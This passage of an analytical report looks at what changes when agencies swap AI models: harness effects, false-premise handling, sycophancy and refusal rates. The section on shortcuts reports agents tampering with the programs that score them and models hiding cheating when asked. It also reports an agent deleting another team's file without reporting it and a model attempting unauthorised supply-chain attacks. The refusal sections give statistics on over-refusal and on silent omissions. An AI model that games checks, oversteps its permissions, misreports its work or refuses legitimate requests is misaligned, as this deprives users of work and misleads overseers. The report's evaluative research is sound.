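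Some services reject a request that is too long, so the failure is visible. Other applications delete the oldest part of the conversation to make room. An employee may say at the start that the applicant is a minor, but forty messages later the model no longer has that fact and answers as if the applicant were an adult.

### Agents built from chained prompts

Many agents pass work through a chain of prompts, in which one prompt makes a plan, the next carries it out and another checks the result. Each step depends on the one before, so a small drop in reliability at every step causes a larger drop across the chain. If each of five steps works 98% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the whole chain works about 90% of the time. If each step works 95% of the time, the chain works about 77% of the time.

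Wang and colleagues tested a chain of four agents that found examples, planned, wrote code and corrected it. The chain solved 92.7% of the HumanEval problems when every agent used GPT-4o, and 87.6% when every agent used the weaker Llama 3.1 70B with the same prompts. Switching only the agent that corrected the code to Llama lowered the score to 88.4%, while switching only the planner barely changed it (92.1%). HumanEval has just 164 problems, so the larger drops amount to seven or eight problems. Still, the result suggests that engineers who replace one model in a chain should first find out which step corrects the others' mistakes.

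The final output may not show where the chain went wrong. For example, a planner can produce a neat but incomplete plan, which another agent then carries out perfectly. To find the error, engineers have to record and inspect what passes between the steps, which they can't do if the agency saves only the final answers.

### One model, two scores

Engineers call the software around a model a harness. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, the harness determines which tools the model can use, what it remembers between requests and how the application manages its context. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model.

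The clearest demonstration comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. In November 2026, the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

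ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference using an earlier version of the model, which scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. At the lowest effort setting above zero, the gap was wider, at 17.5% against 98%.

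OpenAI had found the same problem in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%.

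These are games, and an application that answers one question at a time would gain little from better memory. But an agency that runs a new model in software built for another vendor's model may be using something like the standard setup. It could reject a good model because of faults in its own code, or choose a model for a score that the model cannot reach in the agency's software.

OpenAI recommends its own interface to fix this. The advice is technically sound, but it also benefits OpenAI, because adopting the interface ties an application more closely to one vendor, as GOV.UK Chat's move to Anthropic's development kit did. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and an agency could do the same in its own trials, with one run in the existing application and one with the settings the vendor recommends.

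### How agents behave when a shortcut is available

A successor can fit the existing prompts and tools and still behave differently. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Across 20 models and 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

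Models from the same vendor can behave differently. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation, cheated in 18.6%. An agency that replaced Gemini 4 Neon with Gemini 3.8 Flash would keep its vendor and perhaps its contract, but the new model cheated nearly eight times as often in these tests.

Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The employee who gave the order would have seen a completed task. If the old agent had always left other teams' files alone, nobody would have thought to write a rule against deleting them.

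The exact rates depend heavily on the test. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Some people doubt even GPT-6.2 Astra's excellent result. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows new models closely, found that user feedback on the model was mostly negative. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward and poor at working out what the user wanted. That is one writer's impression, but a test with an automatic grader could miss such a fault.

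A newer model can also behave worse than the one it replaces. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on other people's software more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result reflects the model's own tendencies rather than what a customer would see.

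Other differences are small. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared how well agents running on three different models kept to their rules under pressure. The largest gap between any two models was 3.3 percentage points, and the smallest, 0.7, was within the margin of error. An agency cannot tell in advance whether the difference will be large or small, so it needs to test any agent that can delete files or send messages on the successor model, with restricted permissions.

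### Users who know the old model's mistakes

People adapt to a model too. After a few months, an analyst knows which requests tend to go wrong and which answers need checking. Most of this knowledge about the old model isn't in any manual.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, raised this problem when the Pentagon began to remove Claude. She studies automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. She told Scientific American that she worried about a "slightly heightened risk" of it in the early stages, when people would still be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made new ones. In the magazine's view, the most exposed would be power users, who had built the most customised workflows and knew the old model's weaknesses best.

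A made-up example shows how a better model can produce worse results. Suppose a model copies details from 100 visa forms and gets 80 right, and all 20 of its mistakes are in dates. The staff know this, so they check every date and correct them all. A successor gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes are in names. The staff go on checking the dates, find nothing wrong and grow more confident. Ten wrong names go through, whereas no errors did before, even though the new model makes half as many mistakes.

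*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) demonstrated this effect. Participants judged items on a simulated assembly line with help from an AI adviser. They could accept its recommendation or work out the answer themselves, so they did best if they learned when it tended to be wrong. Partway through, the experimenters switched to a more accurate adviser. When the new adviser made mistakes in cases where the old one had been reliable, the people and the AI together did worse than before.

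The adviser in that experiment was much simpler than a chatbot, and its mistakes followed a pattern that people could learn. A language model's mistakes are less regular, so users may have had only a rough idea of where Claude went wrong. If so, they lost less useful knowledge when it was replaced. But fluent prose also makes new kinds of mistake harder to notice. The experiment is good evidence that the effect exists, but not of how large it would be in an embassy or a command centre.

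### Refitting the application and its users

Bansal and co-authors proposed penalising the new model during training for getting wrong what the old one got right. They also introduced a compatibility score to measure how much of the old model's reliability the new one keeps. The penalty can reduce overall accuracy, and only the vendor can apply it, not an agency that rents the model. If an agency switches from Claude to an OpenAI model, OpenAI has little reason to preserve Claude's particular strengths.

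Agencies can recover some of what a replacement loses by rewriting their prompts, as the Amazon and *PromptBridge* results show. If staff are used to answers that always mention the appeal deadline, an engineer can tell the new model to include it. But rewriting can also make results worse. When Wang and colleagues used an OpenAI tool to rewrite GPT-4o's prompt, o3's score on CodeContests fell from 48.6% to 31.9%. In the chess study, the best tuned prompt for Qwen3.8 27B improved its overall score but made it slightly worse on medium-difficulty puzzles. Agencies therefore need to run the same tests on each rewritten prompt as on the model.

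Users need to learn where the new model makes mistakes. Before the switch, an agency can run both models on a few hundred past requests, pick out the cases that only the new model got wrong, and show them to the staff who will use it. This takes little work if the agency has kept its old requests, and the examples are more useful than a general warning to be careful. Telling staff plainly that the model has changed also helps. StateChat kept its name when the State Department replaced Claude, so an employee who missed the news had little reason to change what they checked.

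Power users would benefit most from a few weeks with the old and new models side by side. They could see which of their prompts still worked and tell colleagues what they found. An agency can usually arrange this when it plans its own upgrade, but the civilian agencies that had to stop using Claude immediately in February 2026 could not.

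## Questions that rest on false premises

After months with one model, an employee may count on it to point out false premises in questions. If its replacement answers such a question without pointing out the false premise, the answer still looks normal. Models differ widely in how they handle false premises, and ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal these differences because almost all their questions have a correct answer.

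### What counts as a false premise

A false-premise question assumes something untrue. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, give the example "How many eyes does the sun have?" They break a question down into simple claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object (the sun, has, eyes). If the question asks for a detail of a false claim, no detail can be correct. "Does the sun have eyes?" is not a false-premise question, because it asks whether the claim is true instead of assuming it.

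Other difficult questions need different responses. If a question is ambiguous, the model should ask which meaning the user intends. An unanswerable question may be sensible, but the information is missing, so the model should say that it doesn't know. These categories can overlap. For example, *BSBench* (2025), a set of 40 impossible questions, takes its subtitle from the search for the largest prime number, which has no answer because there is no largest prime. An employee with a mistaken belief also differs from someone trying to trick a model into giving a false or forbidden answer, because the employee is asking in good faith and would usually want to know about the mistake.

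### A river crossing that never took place

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a chatbot which brigade led an army's crossing of the River Velna on 12 May. (The river and the war are invented.) The army never crossed. It gathered bridging equipment on the east bank, and an early news report wrongly said it had crossed.

The best response corrects the premise. The model replies that it can find no good evidence of a crossing and that most reports place the army on the east bank. The analyst checks, finds the mistake and writes that the army has not crossed.

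A hedged response can look cautious and still leave a false premise in place. Suppose the model replies that accounts differ, but an engineer brigade probably led the crossing. If the finished report says that an engineer brigade "probably" led the crossing, a careful reader will question whether it was that brigade, but not whether the crossing happened.

The model may also invent a unit and reply that the 14th Engineer Brigade led the way. The report then puts a named brigade on the west bank, and the name makes the claim look better sourced than the original mistake. Another analyst adds the brigade to the count of forces there, and a commander may move troops to meet it. If the agency adds the report to the documents its chatbot searches, the next person who asks about the crossing may get an answer that cites the report.

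### Why models accept false premises

Models learn from text in which an answer usually follows a question. Hu and colleagues note that false-premise questions rarely appear in natural text, so a model's training includes few examples of someone rejecting one. Training on only 256 false-premise questions helped a lot. Afterward, models with more than a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) could tell such questions from sound ones more than 70% of the time.

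Human ratings can push models towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that researchers who studied Anthropic's rating data found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also recounts that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the update flattered users too much.

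Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can magnify such a preference. Vendors use the ratings to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the main model towards answers with high scores. In an idealised version of this process, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

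Here β is how strongly the training favours high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose β is 1 and every answer that agrees with the user scores one point more than every answer that corrects the user. The odds of agreement then rise by a factor of e (about 2.7). A model that accepted a false premise 20% of the time would now do so 40% of the time, but one that did so 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. The effect is therefore small where the model was already sure of the facts, so a false premise about an obscure river crossing is riskier than one about the number of eyes on the sun.

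Ratings do not always favour answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic, and on the rest it made the model more truthful. Vendors use their own ratings and reward models, so the share of questions that favour agreement may differ between vendors.

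A chatbot that searches documents can also pick up the error from them. A search for the Velna crossing will probably find the mistaken news report, because it closely matches the question, and may miss accurate accounts that never mention a crossing. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) treats deference to a source and agreement with a user as separate tendencies. A model that readily corrects an employee may therefore still repeat a mistake from a cable.

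### Going along with a known falsehood

Models often answer as if a false premise were true, even when they would reject it if asked about it directly. Hu and colleagues asked several early models whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs, and the models compared the sizes. Most of the same models answered no when asked whether tigers lay eggs.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested this with more than 60,000 invented terms and names. Software recombined parts of real names to produce conferences, elections and battles such as "Hama Battle of Fort", and discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some questions asked whether the thing existed, while others assumed that it did. The table gives the percentage of responses that treated invented events, works and places as real.

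| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means | Asked where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 38 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 19 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 31 | 28 |

When asked whether something it had no record of existed, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost always said no. But when asked where such things were, it gave a location for four in five of them. A question about location leads the model to name a place, and nothing in the question prompts it to check that the thing exists.

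Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested whether a small Italian model, Minerva-7B, still held the correct facts when it repeated falsehoods. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of 25 facts when a question about something else assumed it, but for only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth. They then examined 25 responses that repeated the falsehood although the correct answer was detectable in the model's internal calculations. Erasing the signal for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of them, while erasing a random signal restored it in none. In at least those 11 cases, the model contained the correct answer but the signal for the false word was blocking it.

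An analyst can use this by asking whether there was a crossing before asking who led it. But this check works less well on obscure subjects. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that, on real questions from an internet forum, even the best model tested classified most questions as sound, whether or not they were. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84.

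### Tests and scores

Two older datasets shaped the current tests. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected real questions from a Reddit forum and found that 25% contained false premises. The systems they tested were moderately good at finding the assumptions in a question but struggled to judge whether those assumptions were true. For FalseQA, Hu and colleagues had 20 people write 2,365 false-premise questions, such as "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", and then edit each one as little as possible to remove the false premise. Because each false-premise question is paired with a valid one, a model cannot do well by rejecting every question.

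The second version of BullshitBench (2026), by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that combine real professional terms in ways that look legitimate but mean nothing. Forty are on software, and 15 each are on finance, law, medicine and physics. The project's page, *bullshit benchmark*, lists 13 techniques for writing such questions, including inventing a plausible framework and applying a real mechanism where it does not belong. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every response as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense.

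Arena, which ranks AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. These are some of its figures for clear pushback:

| Vendor | Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74–79% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 12% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 26% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
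| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |

In 2026, UiPath changed the default model in its public-sector assistant from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which clearly rejected about three-quarters of the questions, to GPT-4o, which rejected an eighth. Arena's article has no figure for GPT-4.1, which replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in StateChat that year, but OpenAI released o3 in the same month as GPT-4.1.

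The gap used to be narrower. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Model size explains only part of the gap, since Qwen 3.5 scored 78% while DeepSeek V3.2, a larger model, scored 13%. Arena concludes that vendors can train models to reject nonsense if they choose to.

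A newer model from the same vendor can also do worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points below Gemini 3 Pro, although with only 100 questions, part of that drop could be chance. PhantomBench gives firmer evidence because each subset in the comparison has about a thousand names. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a meaning for 31% of the invented events, works and places, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Arena's article predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so an agency choosing between the latest models would need new results. BullshitBench's questions also differ from the analyst's. A model can often recognise nonsense from the wording alone, but an army crossing a river is plausible, so the model would need to know the facts to tell that the crossing in the analyst's question didn't happen. A high score on BullshitBench is therefore indirect evidence of how a model would handle a mistake about real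 events.

### Longer reasoning

Many models can reason at length before they answer. Arena found that this did not reliably improve results on BullshitBench and made several model families do worse. Arena suggests this is because vendors train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models use the extra time to construct an answer.

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on questions that assumed, with varying strength, that a claim was true. They used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only roughly 2 to 11 percentage points, and the models still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. The models also gave fewer neutral answers when reasoning, so their mistakes sounded more confident.

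The wording, which ranged from a neutral question to a demand for a report with evidence for the claim, mattered a great deal. When the user demanded a report, the models failed to challenge 37–70% of the false claims, even with reasoning. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses that supported false claims and found invented evidence in about 12%, almost all of it where the user had asked for a written piece. This is worrying for government work, where employees often ask chatbots for drafts. An analyst who asks for a paragraph on the Velna crossing is probably less likely to be corrected than one who asks a question about it.

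### How far to trust the scores

All of these recent tests rely on a model to grade at least some answers. In BullshitBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both a judge and the top scorer, which could bias the results in Anthropic's favor. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a blog's reanalysis of 8,000 published responses, found no sign of this. The Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did. GPT-5.2, another judge, scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the others did on a 0-to-2 scale. The three judges disagreed to some extent on 30% of responses, and a standard measure of their agreement fell just short of the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

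The grading also doesn't separate noticing a nonsensical premise from refusing to go along with it, so a model that does only the first gets no credit. Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then built a scoring system for it anyway, and all three judges gave it zero. That seems fair to the user, since a lawyer could end up with a useless scoring system. But the rules also penalise long answers in which the pushback is less prominent, which may explain part of why reasoning models did poorly. Claude's answers averaged about 1,500 characters, against about 3,900 for models with no known link to Claude.

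Ashita Orbis estimated that about 6% of the responses graded as accepting nonsense had explicitly pointed it out. Giving these responses partial credit would raise OpenAI's average from 0.77 to 0.78 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36. The estimate relies on automatic searches for phrases such as "not a real concept", so it will miss some cases, but it suggests that stricter or more lenient grading would not close the gap between the vendors.

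Other graders use different criteria. The judge in *Authority Bias in Language Models* scores each answer 1 or 0, and gives an implicit challenge to the premise the same score as a firm correction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, warns that a grader looking for surface agreement may mistake politeness for acceptance of a false premise. It recommends repeating questions with the user taking a different position, and measuring agreement separately from correctness.

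BullshitBench has only 100 questions, so a score of 48% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The difference between 91% and 48% is far too big to be luck, but if a legal department looks only at the 15 law questions, each answer moves the score by almost seven points. PhantomBench has plenty of items, but people rated its invented names for events, works and places as less specific than real ones, so they may be easier or harder for a model to detect than a plausible mistake by an analyst.

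Even a response that rejects a false premise can mislead, and a grader who looks only for the correction can miss the error. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses that had declined to describe an invented thing and found false information in 11 of them. One model's response to a question about a "Delta Air train crash" that never happened disclaimed knowledge of the event, then described a different, made-up incident.

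### Rejecting true premises

An agency whose new model accepts false premises could tell it in the system prompt to check every question for mistakes. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested this and several more elaborate methods. The methods that caught more false premises almost always also rejected more true ones.

Most questions are sound, which affects how best to handle false premises. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found false premises in about 13% of a sample of 100 real chatbot questions. When they weighted their results to match that share, letting the model answer directly did best overall, even though it rarely caught a false premise.

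With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 94% of the false premises in one dataset and accepted 76% of the true ones. Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions with one premise each, and 130 of the premises are false. The model would catch about 122 of the false premises but also wrongly challenge about 206 of the true ones. Nearly two-thirds of its corrections would be wrong, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. The dataset's questions were artificial, and intelligence analysts' questions may contain a quite different share of false premises, but staff would also learn to ignore a model that challenged everything.

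A model with an older knowledge cut-off, like the one StateChat's users got in March, might more often accept a false report of a recent event or reject a sound question about a real one. Tests therefore need pairs of questions with true and false premises, as in FalseQA, including some about recent events.

### Government evaluations

No government appears to have published an evaluation of how models handle false premises, although one may exist, and agencies may test for this privately. US procurement rules call for "truth-seeking" models, but an agency cannot tell from this general demand for accuracy how often a model will go along with an employee's mistake. The Minerva study is a research paper on a single small model, not an official evaluation, although Davide works at Italy's national statistics institute.

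The lack of public results matters most for systems cut off from the internet. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often avoid describing invented things because a web search finds nothing. They point out that safety and privacy concerns can rule out searching in fields such as health and national security. An agency could therefore test a model in a vendor's public chatbot, see it reject the Velna crossing, and then install it on a classified network where it accepts the same premise. The agency has to repeat the test on the network where its analysts will use the model to find out whether it accepts the premise there.

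## Refusals and unwanted compliance

Over-refusal occurs when a model declines to answer an employee's reasonable question. Unwanted compliance is the opposite error, in which the model carries out a request it should have declined. Replacing a model can change the rate of both errors, and the new model may refuse less on one subject but more on another.

### Where refusals come from

Several layers of a system can produce a refusal. Vendors train their models to decline certain requests, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The vendor's or cloud host's filters can block a request before it reaches the model or cut off an answer partway. An agency can cause refusals through its system prompt, for instance by telling a benefits chatbot not to give legal advice. The vendor's usage policy lists what customers may do, but it blocks requests only if the vendor enforces it. Fortune (2026)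 reported in February that Anthropic had put its two limits on military use in both its contract terms and the safeguards built into Claude.

An agency that changes vendors gets a model with different training, a new usage policy and usually new filters, although a cloud host's own filters may stay if the agency keeps that host. The system prompt also stays, but the new model may respond to it differently. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested several system prompts on 36 biology requests. Refusal rates varied across prompts by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, and by 27 to 87 points for three models from other vendors. An agency that leaves Claude may therefore find that the wording of its system prompt now determines whether the model answers, even if it never had to consider that wording before.

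A vendor's filters can cause more refusals than a model's training. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,290 cybersecurity tasks. Of the 5,614 refusals from commercial models, 99.5% came from a vendor's filter or from an automatic switch to another model. For example, when a request to Claude Opus 5.5 set off the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic's service could pass it to Opus 5, and the customer would get an answer from a model it may never have tested.

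Government versions of a model can differ from public ones in any of these layers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, which the company says refuse less often when handling classified information. Filters are easier to change than training. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) presume that vendors could remove filters fairly easily for a military customer. Vendors publish little about what they have changed. The test results below come from commercial or open versions, so they may not show how often the same model refuses on a classified network.

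### Four ways of not answering

Suppose a health inspector asks a model which toxins might have got into a town's reservoir and how to test for each. In an open refusal, the model says it cannot help, and the inspector looks elsewhere. In a partial answer, it describes some of the tests and says it has left others out for safety reasons. In a deflection, it gives general advice about clean water and suggests calling an expert. In a silent omission, it lists four of the six likely toxins as though the list were complete. If the inspector tests only for those four and finds none, the town may keep drinking water that contains either of the other two.

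Silent omission is the hardest to detect because nothing in the response signals that anything is missing. FitzGerald and colleagues searched responses for phrases such as "I can't" and passed only the matches to a second model, which sorted them into refusals, deflections and cases where the tested model lacked the information. This method would count an incomplete list as an answer if it contained no such phrase. *Refusal Steering* (2025) shows leading Chinese models changing the subject, leaving information out or repeating the official narrative when asked politically sensitive questions, and warns that searches for set phrases miss this. To catch an omission, someone who knows the subject has to write down beforehand what a full answer contains.

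Partial answers made up about 16% of all responses in the study by Weidener and colleagues, and a test that counts only refusals would record them all as compliance.

### Two errors and one refusal rate

An agency might try one model in a research office and another in a public chatbot, and find that each refuses 100 of the 1,000 requests it receives.

| | Model A, research office | Model B, public chatbot |
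|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 980 | 820 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 80 | 0 |
| Requests it should decline | 20 | 180 |
| Requests it should decline but answered | 0 | 80 |
| Total refused | 100 | 100 |

Both models have a refusal rate of 10%, but Model A refused legitimate requests from 80 people, while Model B answered 80 requests that it should have declined. The refusal rate does not show this difference because it depends on the requests as well as on the model.

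Giving both models the same 1,000 requests makes their refusal rates easier to compare, but the rates don't show which requests each model refused. Suppose each model refuses 100. If one refuses 20 more legitimate requests than the other, it also answers 20 more harmful ones. It is worse on both counts, yet the refusal rates are equal. The agency therefore has to label the requests as legitimate or harmful and report, for each model, the share of legitimate requests refused and the share of harmful requests answered.

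Some researchers combine both errors into one score by subtracting the share of safe requests refused from the share of risky requests refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything scores 0. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.555 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.554, but GPT-5.6 Sol refused every risky request and many safe ones, while Opus 4.8 answered more requests of both kinds. Opus 4.8 completed 21.6% of the risky tasks whose results the researchers could check.

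Vendors may reduce one error while increasing the other. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a public leaderboard, pairs questions designed to draw out dangerous information with harmless questions on similar subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 21% of the harmless questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 4%. But the risk score, the average share of harmful details on an expert's checklist that a model reveals, rose from 13 to 38. *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper behind the leaderboard, describes this as trading harm for helpfulness.

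Studies disagree on how general this trade-off is. Two older tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, made over-refusal widely known, and OR-Bench found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found the same with newer questions, though its results did not match XSTest's. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found almost no relationship between how often they refused harmless instructions and how often they carried out harmful ones. The Claude and GPT-5 models were among the least likely to carry out harmful instructions, yet they refused no more harmless ones than much riskier models did. An agency therefore need not assume that a safer successor will be less useful.

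### Military questions

FitzGerald and colleagues had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of each kind of response for some of the models.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0 |
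| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5 | 87.3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

The State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, which answered about a quarter as many of the study's questions. All six OpenAI models in the study refused at least 87% of them. The veterans chose questions that were likely to provoke refusals, so a diplomat would see far fewer refusals in ordinary work. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable.

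Models rarely refuse other military questions. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Fifteen models refused none, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%. Most of the models tested were small or old, and the researchers had screened the questions for violent content. A model may therefore explain the rules of engagement but refuse to describe how an enemy builds its bombs.

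On Scale AI's leaderboard, GPT-4.1 had a risk score of 53, against 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of the model in StateChat. It refused 2.9% of harmless questions, against Claude's 5.0%. So GPT-4.1 refused most of the veterans' questions but gave away more when experts tried to get dangerous information out of it. An agency that looked at only one of these tests would misjudge the model.

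### Biology and cybersecurity

Weidener and colleagues tested whether models distinguish between safe and dangerous biology by writing 47 protein-design tasks and giving each one three targets. One was an ordinary human protein, one came from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and one was a toxin or came from a pathogen under the tightest controls. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

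| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or tightly controlled pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

Grok 4.20 distinguished most clearly between the safest and riskiest targets. A model shouldn't necessarily refuse every request in the last column, because vaccine researchers make similar ones. The study therefore added 15 requests with an explicitly harmful purpose and tried each one five times on each model. The Claude models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 refused all 75 attempts, while Mistral Large 3 refused only one.

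Upgrading from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 would have more than doubled refusals on human proteins, without increasing refusals on the riskiest targets, where the rate was already 100%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behavior is stable within model families, but it studied open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves. The finding may not apply to commercial models, because vendors can change their filters as well as the models.

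These refusals may have affected at least one agency. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude's restrictions on the word "pathogen" impeded its work, but cites no source. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude models refused more selectively, rejecting only 35% of requests to write analysis software involving dangerous pathogens but all of the corresponding design requests.

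In cybersecurity, five of the seven commercial models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every risky request, but also 28% to 62% of safe ones. The refusal rates for safe requests depend partly on what the researchers counted as safe. They included some limited demonstrations of a software flaw, so a vendor that blocked all such demonstrations would refuse 27% of the safe requests for that reason alone. GPT-6 Astra refused only slightly more than that. The three open-weight models almost never refused and completed 59–64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check.

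Explaining the purpose of a request did not reliably help. When the prompt mentioned a security job, a class assignment or another legitimate reason, Claude Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra answered more risky ones.

### Law, medicine and politics

Police and prosecutors have to ask about crimes, but telling a model that it is working in a legal setting can make it refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested four small open-weight models of a kind that a court could run on its own computers. Giving them a legal role raised refusals of harmless requests by a factor of 2 to 20. The effect also appeared with real legal documents. A system prompt saying that the model assists a criminal court could therefore make some replacement models less useful.

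Refusals of medical questions are rare. *HealMed* (2026), which counted a response as a refusal only if it contained no useful information, found rates of 0.44% for GPT-4o, 0.06% for GPT-5.4 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash. Refusals were more common when models had to act. In the study of robotic health attendants, models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%.

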